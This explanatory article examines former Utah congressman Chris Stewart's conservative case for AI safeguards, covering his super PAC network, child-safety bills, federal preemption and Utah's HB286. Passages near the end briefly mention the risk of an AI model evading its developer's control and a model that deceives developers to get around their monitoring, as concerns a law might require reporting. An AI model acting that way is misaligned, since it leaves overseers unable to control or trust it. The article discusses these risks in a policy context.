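# Chris Stewart's conservative case for AI safety rules

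## Who is Chris Stewart, and how did he come to campaign for AI rules?

Chris Stewart (born 1960) is a former Republican congressman from Utah who campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. With Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, he founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs politicians of either party who favour AI safeguards. He also runs its Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values. These safeguards, also called guardrails, are legal duties on AI developers, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, disclosing its risks, or protecting minors who talk to it. The testing duties mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

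Congress has passed no general law of this kind. A few states have, and an influential group of Republicans and much of the AI industry want the federal government to override those states' laws with one light national standard. Stewart is also a Republican and shares his party's worry about China, but he argues that conservatives should want the rules.

### From the Air Force to Congress

Stewart grew up on a dairy farm in northern Utah, earned an economics degree at Utah State University and joined the Air Force in 1984. He served for fourteen years, flying rescue helicopters and then the B-1B bomber. In 1995 he was the senior project officer for a record flight in which two B-1s circled the world without landing in 36 hours and 13 minutes. He later ran the Shipley Group, an energy and environmental consulting company, and wrote books, including several techno-thrillers and two popular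 histories with his brother Ted, a federal judge.

He represented Utah's 2nd District from January 2013 until September 2023. He resigned to spend more time with his ailing wife, the Deseret News reported. Celeste Maloy, who had been the chief legal counsel in his congressional office, won the seat. According to the newspaper's author page, *Chris Stewart*, he was a senior member of the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the country's spy agencies, and also served on the Appropriations Committee and the House China Task Force.

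Little in Stewart's record suggested he would become an advocate of regulation. In 2014 he sponsored a bill to open the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisory board to more experts from industry, and another to take heavy weapons away from federal regulatory agencies. He wanted a lower corporate tax rate and voted for the 2017 tax cuts. He compared Donald Trump to Mussolini in 2016, but then became one of Trump's steadiest defenders in the House and voted with him about 95% of the time. His 2023 proposal to keep children under 16 off social media comes closest to a precedent for his AI work.

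### Project Maven and the reasons he gives

Stewart traces his interest in AI to the Intelligence Committee. He told the Deseret News in June 2026 that no one understands better than he does how much it matters to beat China in AI, but that the committee's part in approving Project Maven had shown him the risks. The Defense Department launched Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence, starting with software that picks out objects in surveillance images and video. The project continues today under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

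The account fits the dates, since Stewart sat on the committee when the programme began, but it lacks detail. The paper paraphrases him and does not report what about Maven alarmed him. When he then summarised his concerns in his own words, he named privacy, the protection of children, and testing models before release "so that we know what potential threats they have". He left out weapons and targeting, the obvious worries about a military programme. Privacy may be the link, because software that can sift drone footage can also sift other footage, but Stewart did not make that connection himself. He gave this explanation almost three years after leaving Congress, when he was already running a super PAC on the issue, so it is better evidence of how he presents his motives than of what he thought in 2017.

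His list also changes with the setting. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes a press release from the end of the same month, in which he again mentioned children but replaced his other concerns with American workers and keeping advanced technology from "adversaries like China".

### Two launches in six weeks

Stewart took his first public role in AI policy on 15 October 2025, when the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made him chair of its new AI and emerging technology team. His colleagues there included Dean Woodley Ball, who had just served as an AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Yusuf Mahmood, a lawyer who had researched federal deregulation for AI infrastructure. In the institute's announcement, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025), Stewart said the team took inspiration from the AI Action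 Plan, the White House programme of July 2025 for speeding up American AI. He said "America cannot afford to fall behind" and called for policy "rooted in American values" that would promote innovation and protect national security.

Six weeks later, on 25 November, he and Carson announced Public First, with one super PAC for each party and a plan to raise $50 million. This time Stewart spoke about what he called government's failure to act on earlier technologies. Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* quoted him as saying that with AI "we can't afford to make the same missteps", and that the issue was whether the country would have "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created".

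In October Stewart warned against America lagging in AI, and in November he warned against leaving AI without oversight. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want American companies to win and also want someone to check their products. The October announcement did mention transparency and the protection of families and workers. But Stewart did not ask for a legal duty on any AI developer in either of his October statements, and his November statement, as Slashdot quoted it, did not mention innovation or China. He was also addressing different audiences, speaking in October for a think tank that promotes the president's agenda and in November beside a Democrat at the start of a fundraising drive.

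The institute's programme was closer to the October message. One day before the Public First launch, the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced "Winning the AI Race", a three-year, $10 million project to write a conservative AI strategy. Its aims did include protecting children and defending workers, alongside productivity, manufacturing jobs and cutting red tape. The announcement does not mention Stewart, who was only weeks into his post.

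Stewart no longer holds that post. By 15 September 2026 the America First Policy Institute was describing Michael Faulkender, its co-chair for economy and trade policy, as its chair of AI and emerging technology, and its 2026 staff list does not include Stewart. Neither he nor the institute appears to have announced when he left or why.

The institute has since taken positions that seem at odds with his present work. In August it sided with the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, in a court fight with Anthropic, the AI company that is the main funder of Stewart's network. In its September statement it argued for handling AI's national-security risks "through existing authorities", meaning without new law. No public evidence links his departure to either position, and he may have left well before the institute took them.

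### How the nonprofit and its super PACs fit together

A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on elections, provided it stays independent of the candidates it helps. *Registering as a Super PAC*, from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, states that such a committee may not contribute to a federal candidate, whether in cash, in kind or through advertising planned with the campaign. Defending Our Values can therefore buy television ads praising a Republican candidate, but it cannot plan their timing with her campaign.

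Public First Action does not have to report its donors, as super PACs do, because it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after the section of the tax code that covers "social welfare" groups. Such groups may campaign on issues and give money to super PACs, whose filings then list the nonprofit as the donor. The public learns where the money originally came from only if someone chooses to announce it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

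The names confuse even careful readers. At the launch "Public First" was the nonprofit, whose job, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, was to educate the public about AI and press for safety and transparency. The nonprofit now goes by Public First Action, and Public First is the name of a third super PAC, which works with both parties. Citation Needed, a publication that tracks the technology industry's political money, treats that third committee as the lead one. The arrangement in 2026 looks like this:

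| Body | Kind | Party | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Both | Stewart and Carson, co-founders |
| Public First | Super PAC | Both | |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC | Republican | Stewart |
| Jobs and Democracy | Super PAC | Democratic | Carson |

According to Citation Needed, Defending Our Values registered on the day of the launch. The FEC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), which the committee filed in August, lists both Public First and Jobs and Democracy as related groups.

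Splitting the committees by party is useful because a Republican in a primary gains little from the praise of a group that also helps elect Democrats. An advertisement from Defending Our Values, a committee run by a former Republican congressman, avoids that problem. But the split is also easy for opponents to criticize, since all the committees belong to one network and share a major funder.

### The rival network and the fight over state laws

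Stewart and Carson built Public First in response to Leading the Future, a super PAC network. Investors and executives from the AI industry started the network in August 2025 with $100 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports friendly politicians in both parties and opposes those it regards as holding the industry back. Like Public First, it works through committees with other names. One of them, American Mission, favours candidates who want lighter regulation and was the largest AI-related spender in Texas's congressional races by mid-March 2026, the Texas Tribune (2026) found. Another, Think Big, has backed a Democrat in Utah.

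Leading the Future accepts some AI rules. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, want rapid development and light regulation, which they present as crucial to the race with China. In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), they promised to back candidates who would advance "a national regulatory framework" that creates jobs and keeps users and families safe. Brockman and his wife Anna call their view "AI centrism". They favour "thoughtful regulation", according to Raw Story's *'Transcends party labels'*, but think most developers should carry "minimal additional regulatory burden". Stewart uses much of the same vocabulary, but the two camps disagree about how heavy the duties should be and which government should impose them.

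That last dispute concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating a subject. A preemptive AI law could be strict or weak. A moratorium is blunter, since it would stop states from enforcing their AI laws for a set number of years, and Congress could enact one without putting any rules in their place.

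In October 2025 the industry's network set up an offshoot, Build American AI, to run issue advertisements. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described this as part of a push for "federal, not state, regulation". By then California had passed a law that requires large AI companies to publish safety policies and follow them. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which requires developers to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. In the week that Stewart and Carson went public, a White House proposal to ban state AI regulation leaked to the press and then stalled, with Republicans divided over it.

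Public First arose from a fear that money on this scale would frighten politicians away from the subject. Leading the Future had made an example of Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress as a Democrat. One early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Molly White, an independent researcher who follows the industry, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would hardly change federal policy and that the spending was largely a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, 2026). If she is right, politicians who back safeguards need some assurance of help against such advertisements. Carson promised in the June 2026 release quoted by Axios that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

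Stewart and Carson meant their network to be a counterweight to opponents they accused of trying "to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation", and set a target of half the other side's $100 million. The word "counterweight" fits less well now than it did in November 2025. Citation Needed reports that Anthropic is the network's chief funder, and that critics suspect the company of pushing policies that would help its own business. White also thinks the contest reflects the commercial rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's backing does not make the safeguards a bad idea, but Stewart cannot simply describe the fight as the public against the AI companies when one of the largest is on his side.

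His role in the campaign has become more openly Republican. At the launch he had insisted that this "isn't a partisan issue". In July 2026 Public First Action began a project aimed at conservatives, with polling of their views on AI and advertisements for Republican lawmakers who support regulation. One beneficiary was Byron Donalds of Florida, whose campaign for governor had also received help from Leading the Future. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Stewart said AI executives had spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail is an attack on innovation, and added that "Republicans know better".

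## Why does he say AI safety is a conservative cause?

Stewart does not seem to have laid out his whole case in one place. It is spread across press releases, a newspaper interview and two opinion articles, only one of them about AI. He thinks government failed to act on earlier technologies and that AI executives resist every limit. He also expects foreign adversaries to use AI against American networks. He concludes that the federal government should set what he described to the Deseret News as "reasonable guidelines for AI development".

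Little of this is distinctively conservative, and Stewart mostly doesn't say that it is. In the same interview he called the issue "not particularly partisan". He appeals to conservatives by arguing that AI rules serve aims they already hold, such as protecting children and keeping technology from China, rather than by starting from a principle like limited government. Whether each aim supports AI safety rules has to be checked separately, because a Republican can want children off Instagram, or advanced chips kept out of China, without wanting anyone to test a frontier model.

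### His 2023 bill on children and social media

Stewart has worked on children's safety longer than on anything else in his list. In February 2023 he introduced a bill to keep children under 16 off social media. GovTrack Insider reported that he told Fox News Digital the suicide of a family friend's 16-year-old daughter had inspired it. He compared social media to other things the law keeps from children: "We protect our children from drinking, from smoking, from driving" (Washington Post, quoted in IAPP's *Proposed US legislation bans children from social media platforms*).

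The *Social Media Child Protection Act*, a 2023 bill that never became law, would have barred platforms from admitting anyone under 16, even with a parent's approval. Platforms would have had to verify every user's age, including adults', either from a government document such as a driver's licence or by "another reasonable method of verification". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general could both have acted against violators. Parents of an injured child could have sued for damages, including punitive damages.

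### The Parents Over Platforms Act

By June 2026 Stewart was backing a milder approach. In *Putting parents back in control*, Stewart (2026) urged Congress to pass the Parents Over Platforms Act, a bill from Senators Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat. As he explains it, a parent sets the child's age status once, when setting up the device. The device then signals only to high-risk apps, such as social networks, that the user is a minor, and those apps must protect the child. He thinks this leaves parents in charge, spares small developers of harmless apps, and avoids the free-speech problems that have defeated other online safety laws.

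His description is more generous than the text of the *Parents Over Platforms Act* (2026), as Moran and Rosen introduced it in the Senate:

| Step | Stewart's description | The Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the age | A parent enters it on the device | The app store asks the account holder to declare it, and may get a child's age from the parent instead |
| Sending the signal | Only high-risk apps receive it | Any app can receive it that is for adults only or treats adults and minors differently, if the user or parent has agreed to share it |
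| Acting on it | The app turns off addictive feeds, stops invasive data collection and blocks inappropriate content | The app shows minors no personalised advertising, keeps them out of features its developer reserves for adults, and gets consent for content the developer has marked as needing parental guidance |

The bill would give parents real control in one respect, by requiring app stores to let them block a child from getting or using a covered app. But it wouldn't require anyone to switch off an addictive feed. Its advertising ban would still let a company target ads at a child based on what the child does in the company's own apps. Coverage also depends on whether an app treats adults and minors differently, so a risky app that treats everyone alike could be left out. The developer decides which kind of app it has and is responsible if that decision is wrong.

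The Age Verification Providers Association's *The "Parents Over Platforms Act" Has Gotten Its Name Backwards* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that platforms "need do almost nothing new to comply". The association represents companies that sell age checks, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a stricter law, but the bill's text supports the complaint on addictive feeds.

### His quarrel with other conservatives over app stores

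Stewart wrote the article partly to argue against a rival bill, the App Store Accountability Act. It would make app stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Stewart's state, is a sponsor. Gioino (2026) reported in *Social media companies are scrambling to verify minors online* that a House committee approved the bill 26 to 23 in March 2026.

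His first objection is about privacy, which was also the first concern he listed to the Deseret News. He says the bill would require government IDs or biometric scans "just to download an app", end anonymity for adults and leave app stores holding identity data that criminals would want to steal. He also says the bill fails to address the harm that Facebook and Instagram do to children, and that Meta, which owns both, supports it for that reason.

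Many family-policy conservatives, however, support the bill. The office of Rep. John James, its House sponsor, lists Concerned Women for America, the Family Policy Alliance and Citizens for Renewing America among the supporters. The America First Policy Institute, which had made Stewart its AI chair, published its own model version in March 2026, arguing that "multi-trillion-dollar companies cannot enter into sophisticated contracts with minors". On this view, app stores already break an old rule of contract law every time they let a child accept their terms, and the bill would only make them follow it.

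Supporters also respond to privacy concerns. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Sen. Mike Lee, the bill forbids keeping, sharing or selling data on users' age categories. The Institute for Family Studies, a pro-family think tank, adds that Apple and Google can already estimate a user's age reliably and pass the age category to apps anonymously. Even the Washington Examiner's hostile article *Congress offers lose-lose trade* (2026) describes the required checks as "commercially reasonable methods", which need not mean a passport or a face scan. Some stores might well ask for documents to be safe, but Stewart presents this as a requirement when it looks like one option among several.

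His own 2023 bill also listed this option first. David McGarry criticized that bill in the libertarian magazine Reason. In *A New Federal Bill Could Require You To Show Facebook and Twitter* (2023), he warned that users might have to show the two sites their government ID, and he thought the bill would serve neither young teenagers nor adults. Stewart now makes much the same complaint about the rival bill on app stores. His bill covered social media accounts and the rival bill covers every app download, but both involve checking the age of adults to find the children. His 2026 article does not mention the 2023 bill or explain why he changed his mind.

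Stewart's point about Meta is better supported, but it helps him less than he thinks. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2025) identified the Digital Childhood Alliance, a leading promoter of the app store bill, as backed by Meta. The alliance also paid for the poll that found 88% of parents want app stores to require their approval, a figure the bill's supporters often cite. But Apple and Google have endorsed the bill Stewart prefers. Eleanor Kennelly Gaetan of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which organised a letter against that bill from more than a hundred groups, called it "a gift to Big Tech" in Movieguide's *Does This Act Really Keep Kids Safe?* Large technology companies back each bill because it puts more of the work on their rivals.

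Between 2023 and 2026, Stewart moved towards lighter regulation. He gave up the outright ban, and the bill he now supports leaves enforcement to the FTC and gives parents no right to sue. It would also override related state laws. According to a guest article in Utah's Daily Herald, these include the app store law that Utah passed in 2025.

### How much of this applies to chatbots

Stewart's June article does not mention AI, and his 2023 bill could not have covered a chatbot. The bill defined a social media platform as a service where people mainly interact with content made by other users, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model.

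The Parents Over Platforms Act could cover a chatbot app if its developer treated minors differently from adults. A parent could then block the app, and the developer would have to keep minors out of any adults-only mode. But the bill does not regulate what a chatbot may say to a lonely or suicidal teenager, which is the danger other Republicans stress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, calls the child's bedroom AI's "most dangerous frontier". In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, has introduced the GUARD Act to protect minors from chatbots that mimic romantic and social companionship, according to the Office of Rep. Blake Moore (2026). Stewart's organisation has run advertisements for Hawley, but Stewart does not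 appear to have taken a position on the GUARD Act.

The app store bill may even do more about chatbots than the one he supports. Thayer (2026), in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, points out that most children reach AI services through app stores. Requiring a parent to approve each download would cover a chatbot whether or not its developer had a separate setting for minors.

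His comparison with alcohol and cigarettes does carry over from social media to AI. If a company sells something that harms children, the law can make the company keep it from them. This reasoning arguably fits chatbots better than social media, because Facebook can say that other users wrote the posts that hurt a child, but a chatbot company can't blame another user for what its chatbot wrote.

### Who should answer for the harm

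In July 2026, as he launched a $15 million project to support Republican candidates, Stewart accused AI executives of treating any guardrail as an attack on innovation. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), the first $7 million or so went on advertisements for lawmakers including Hawley and Tom Cotton of Arkansas. The accusation is campaign language and overstates the case. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework that keeps users safe, and Anthropic, itself an AI company, helps to pay for Stewart's side. It would be more accurate to say that his opponents accept guardrails in general but spend money against politicians who propose particular ones.

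His article on children makes a more useful argument about accountability, that an app store cannot police the workings of the millions of programs it carries and the duty should fall on the app that does the harm. Conservatives can recognise this as ordinary personal responsibility applied to companies. He also wants the duty to match the risk, so that small firms with harmless products do not carry the costs of large ones. A law that covered only the most capable AI models would meet that condition.

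But applying the idea to AI raises a problem he has not addressed. When an AI developer sells a chatbot directly to the public, the developer is plainly the platform. But developers also license their models to thousands of other businesses, which build their own products on them. Such a developer could borrow Stewart's argument about app stores and say that it cannot supervise what every customer does.

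The comparison is imperfect because Apple does not write the apps in its store, whereas an AI developer trains its own model. If the model can help someone break into a hospital's network, every product built on it may be able to do the same, and the developer is best placed to find that out before release. Stewart's principle therefore supports a duty to test the model much more strongly than it supports making the developer liable for each customer's misuse.

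### Early access to new models

Stewart's most detailed statement on frontier models is *America must put AI to work defending our critical infrastructure*, which he published in the Washington Examiner on 2 August 2026. He starts from his years on the Intelligence Committee, where he says he learned that America's adversaries constantly look for new weaknesses. AI makes that search faster, and he cites a joint warning about this from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but a hospital has no head start if it receives a new model on the same day as the hackers.

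President Trump had recently signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Stewart says the order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to help public authorities and infrastructure operators get advanced AI tools for cyber defence. He says it also sets up a voluntary framework in which AI developers and the government choose trusted partners to receive new models before the public does. Stewart calls this "the right foundation" and wants the administration to include banks, hospitals, electric utilities, and telephone and broadband companies among the partners. He also asks for the process to be secure and for CISA to be closely involved.

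The proposal makes sense given its aims, and it fits easily into a party that cares about national defence. But every extra organisation with early access is another place from which an unreleased model could leak to the adversaries Stewart worries about. To address this, he says the process should require secure testing, protect sensitive information and keep CISA involved, but he does not explain how this would work across so many companies.

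Early access for utilities also differs from the pre-release testing Stewart called for in June. A safety tester examines the model to learn, for example, whether it could help an amateur attack a power grid, and a bad result might be a reason to delay the release. A utility with early access uses the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own network, and the developer releases the model on schedule. In his August article, Stewart does not say that anyone should be able to hold back a dangerous model.

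Stewart has not clearly said that testing should be compulsory. He told the Deseret News that he was encouraged by the administration's requests for early federal access to new models, and he talks about "guidelines" and "guidance". But Carson, his Democratic co-founder, has called for testing before release, mandatory standards and audits as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit. He has also said that "voluntary commitments will not cut it".

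This difference is not simply partisan, since Stewart could ask for more than he does and still have support from prominent Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reported that more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging the White House to make review of the most powerful models mandatory. According to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in September 2026 that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me", although Trump saw no role for Congress.

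### China and American workers

On China, Stewart's network has mostly promoted export controls. Defending Our Values ran advertisements for Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). In July the organisation promised advertisements for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of semiconductors and sensitive technology. These controls apply to companies that sell chips abroad and don't stop a country's own developers from releasing untested models.

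Stewart could use his concern about China to argue for rules on AI developers. In June he said he wants to keep "our most advanced technology" from China. That should include trained models as well as chips, and a law could require developers to protect the models from theft. He has not made this argument explicitly. His concern about China can also work against him, because opponents of regulation cite the same rivalry to argue that rules would slow American companies.

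He has said even less about workers. He spoke of protecting them when he joined the America First Policy Institute and of "defending American workers" in June 2026, and he discussed job losses on a podcast, Fox News Radio's *Is Congress Capable of Regulating AI?* Public First Action uses its questionnaire to ask candidates about AI's effects on the workforce. But Stewart has not publicly proposed a measure such as retraining, notice of AI-related layoffs or limits on automation. Testing models for dangerous abilities would not save jobs either, so at present he mentions workers in speeches and releases more than he bases his argument on them.

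### What he leaves out

Security is therefore his best reason for rules on frontier models in particular. If a new model can find flaws in a bank's software, someone should know before the public gets it, and a conservative who accepts the government's duty to defend the country has little reason to object. This reasoning could easily extend to a legal requirement, though Stewart has not clearly called for one.

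His security argument is about people misusing AI. The threats he names are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other "malicious actors". He does not appear to have spoken publicly about humans losing control of AI systems, a central worry for many AI safety researchers. His call for "meaningful oversight" at the November 2025 launch comes closest. Carson went further that day and spoke of "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity", according to Eth in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Republicans can raise the concern publicly, since Hawley put the fear of AI controlling people in the title of his article.

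Stewart may leave out the risk of losing control of AI because hackers and foreign spies are easier to explain to voters, or because he doesn't share the worry. Either way, the omission limits what his argument can support. Giving trusted companies early access to a model helps them defend against outside attackers, but it would do little about a model that evaded its developer's control before those companies received it. A legislator who relied only on Stewart's reasons might require tests of what criminals could do with a model but not of how the model behaves when acting on its own.

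## Does he want the states or Washington to write the rules?

Stewart told the Deseret News in June 2026 that his organisation's "whole purpose" was to get "guidance from the federal government". He also said he was "disappointed" that the White House had stopped Utah from passing an AI law of its own. Republicans have argued since 2025 over whether the states should regulate AI at all, and both sides could find some support in his remarks.

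### From the moratorium to the Trump accord

The argument started in 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the idea, describes the House version as a standalone nationwide ban. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money instead, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the funds. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to strike the provision, and the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1.

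The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that preemption "may soon return in a new guise". Within months, House leaders tried to put it in the annual defence bill and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order in December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened states with funding penalties, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court victory or an act of Congress.

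In March 2026 the White House published a framework for such an act. AP reported that it would preempt state laws the administration considered "too burdensome" but allow some rules to protect children and copyrighted material. A bipartisan House draft followed in June that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime" because it would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. She spoke at a press conference held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that Stewart's co-founder Brad Carson leads, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

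A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would leave state rules for minors in place. In November one of its two sponsors, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a revised version that would let state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither version has become law.

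Meanwhile, Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. The standards are voluntary, though CBS News' headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), quotes a stronger description. Robles' *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

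On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is not a law, so nobody can sue a company for missing a deadline, and every state law remains in force.

In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first White House press secretary, urged his party to write the accord into law before the 2028 election. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

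### What happened to Utah's bill

The state bill that disappointed Stewart was HB286, from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked in sales at Google. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defined a frontier developer as one that had used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of the bill's duties applied only to frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

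The bill would have required those companies to write and follow a public safety plan. Before releasing a new frontier model, they would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators had helped assess them. A company running a chatbot with at least a million monthly users also needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use the chatbot. Companies had 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's AI office, and 24 hours to alert the police or another safety agency if lives were in imminent danger. Fines ran up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the bill protected employees who reported safety concerns.

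HB286 did not set a minimum safety standard for models to meet or give Utah the power to approve or block them. It went further than Stewart's own arguments on one point, because its definition of catastrophic risk included a model "evading control of the frontier developer or user" and so contributing to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have had to report a model that deceived them to get around their monitoring, if the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

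A Utah House committee approved H.B. 286 without dissent on 27 January. The House set the bill aside on 5 February, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* (2026). The White House objected a week later. Its one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and says it "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", without giving reasons.

UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reverses the order of these events, putting the memo first. The order matters less than it seems, because the White House was already lobbying against the bill in private. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reports that its officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would satisfy them. HB286 never got a vote of the full House. BillTrack50 (2026)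 shows it filed with the House's failed bills on 6 March, so it died in the House, not in the Senate as some reports say.

Utah's Republican leaders also had their own objections. House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News (2026) that HB286 "went well beyond protecting kids". Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, complained that it tried to shape a general technology when Utah's earlier laws had dealt with particular products. The same leaders backed another of Fiefia's bills, which barred chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm. The White House helped to stop HB286, but these leaders would have been reluctant to pass it even if the White House had not intervened.

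The Deseret News quotes only one word from Stewart on the subject, "disappointed", and he did not criticise Trump by name there. Celeste Maloy, the congresswoman who used to work for him, had acted as a go-between for Utah's legislators and the White House during the dispute.

### The argument for one national rule

The industry-aligned Republicans' first complaint is the patchwork of state laws. AP counted more than 1,000 AI proposals in state legislatures by April 2026. If even a small share pass, a company selling nationwide must follow many sets of definitions and deadlines. Google can afford that but a start-up may not be able to, so rules meant to restrain large companies could protect them from competition. Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, said there was "broad public demand" for "a uniform national approach", according to Newsio's *AI super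 PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025).

This view also has support outside the AI companies. The signers of Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) include the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and the Mackinac Center in Michigan, free-market groups that usually work on state policy.

The point about small firms is a weak objection to HB286, because the bill would have exempted start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue from nearly all of its provisions. It is stronger as a prediction about other states, since another legislature might set a lower threshold and the Utah bill could not have prevented that.

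Their second complaint is that Democratic states will set policy for everyone. The most significant state laws on frontier models come from California and New York. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it will probably write one safety plan to suit the strictest state. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time of the Utah dispute, had already criticised California's law as part of the patchwork, and Axios noted that HB286 resembled it. Fiefia's supporters could reply that similar laws reduce the patchwork. But a Utah bill that resembles California's law won't reassure a conservative who dislikes California's influence.

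The third complaint is that burdensome rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Publishing a risk summary would cost the companies HB286 covered very little compared with training the model, and the bill let them redact trade secrets and anything that threatened national security. Dan McCay, a Republican state senator, told AP that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". That seems unlikely, since the bill's thresholds depended on a company's revenue and computing power, not where it was based.

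A better objection is that states are suited to regulating only some parts of AI. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, told a panel that the state should regulate how companies deploy AI and leave the development of the underlying technology alone. This division is sensible because Utah can decide what a chatbot may say to a child in Utah without affecting anyone in Ohio, while duties on the training of a model affect everyone who uses it. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a constitutional version of the argument in congressional testimony. He said that the federal government alone is responsible for matters that affect the whole country's economic and political stability, and that its failure to act does not entitle the states to step in.

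This objection is awkward for Stewart because his best reason for rules on frontier models is security, and national defence is one of the clearest federal responsibilities. His concern for children is a much better argument for state laws.

### The states' rights reply

Stewart has probably answered some of this himself. On 23 February 2026 the Deseret News published an opinion article defending HB286. Its writer had served in Congress, spent "nearly a decade" on the House Intelligence Committee and written in the paper four years earlier about Utah's response to COVID-19. Vote Smart's *What do Republicans stand for* (2022) reproduces a matching column by someone who then represented Utah in Washington. The article's arguments are very likely Stewart's because these biographical details all fit him, but the details don't prove that he wrote it.

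Stewart's main argument for state rules is that "proximity leads to better policy". He quotes Ronald Reagan's joke about the terrifying words "I'm from the government and I'm here to help", and contrasts Washington with Utah, where legislators raise their children in the neighbourhoods they represent. This familiar conservative argument works for the child protection half of HB286. It works less well for the other half, because a legislator in Salt Lake City lives no closer to a data centre in Texas than a congressman does, and may have less access to classified information about what AI models can do.

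On competition with China, the writer says that other countries adopt American technology partly because they trust it, and that transparency adds to that trust and sets the United States apart from the Chinese Communist Party. That may be true over the long run, but it doesn't address the fear of falling behind China in the next two years.

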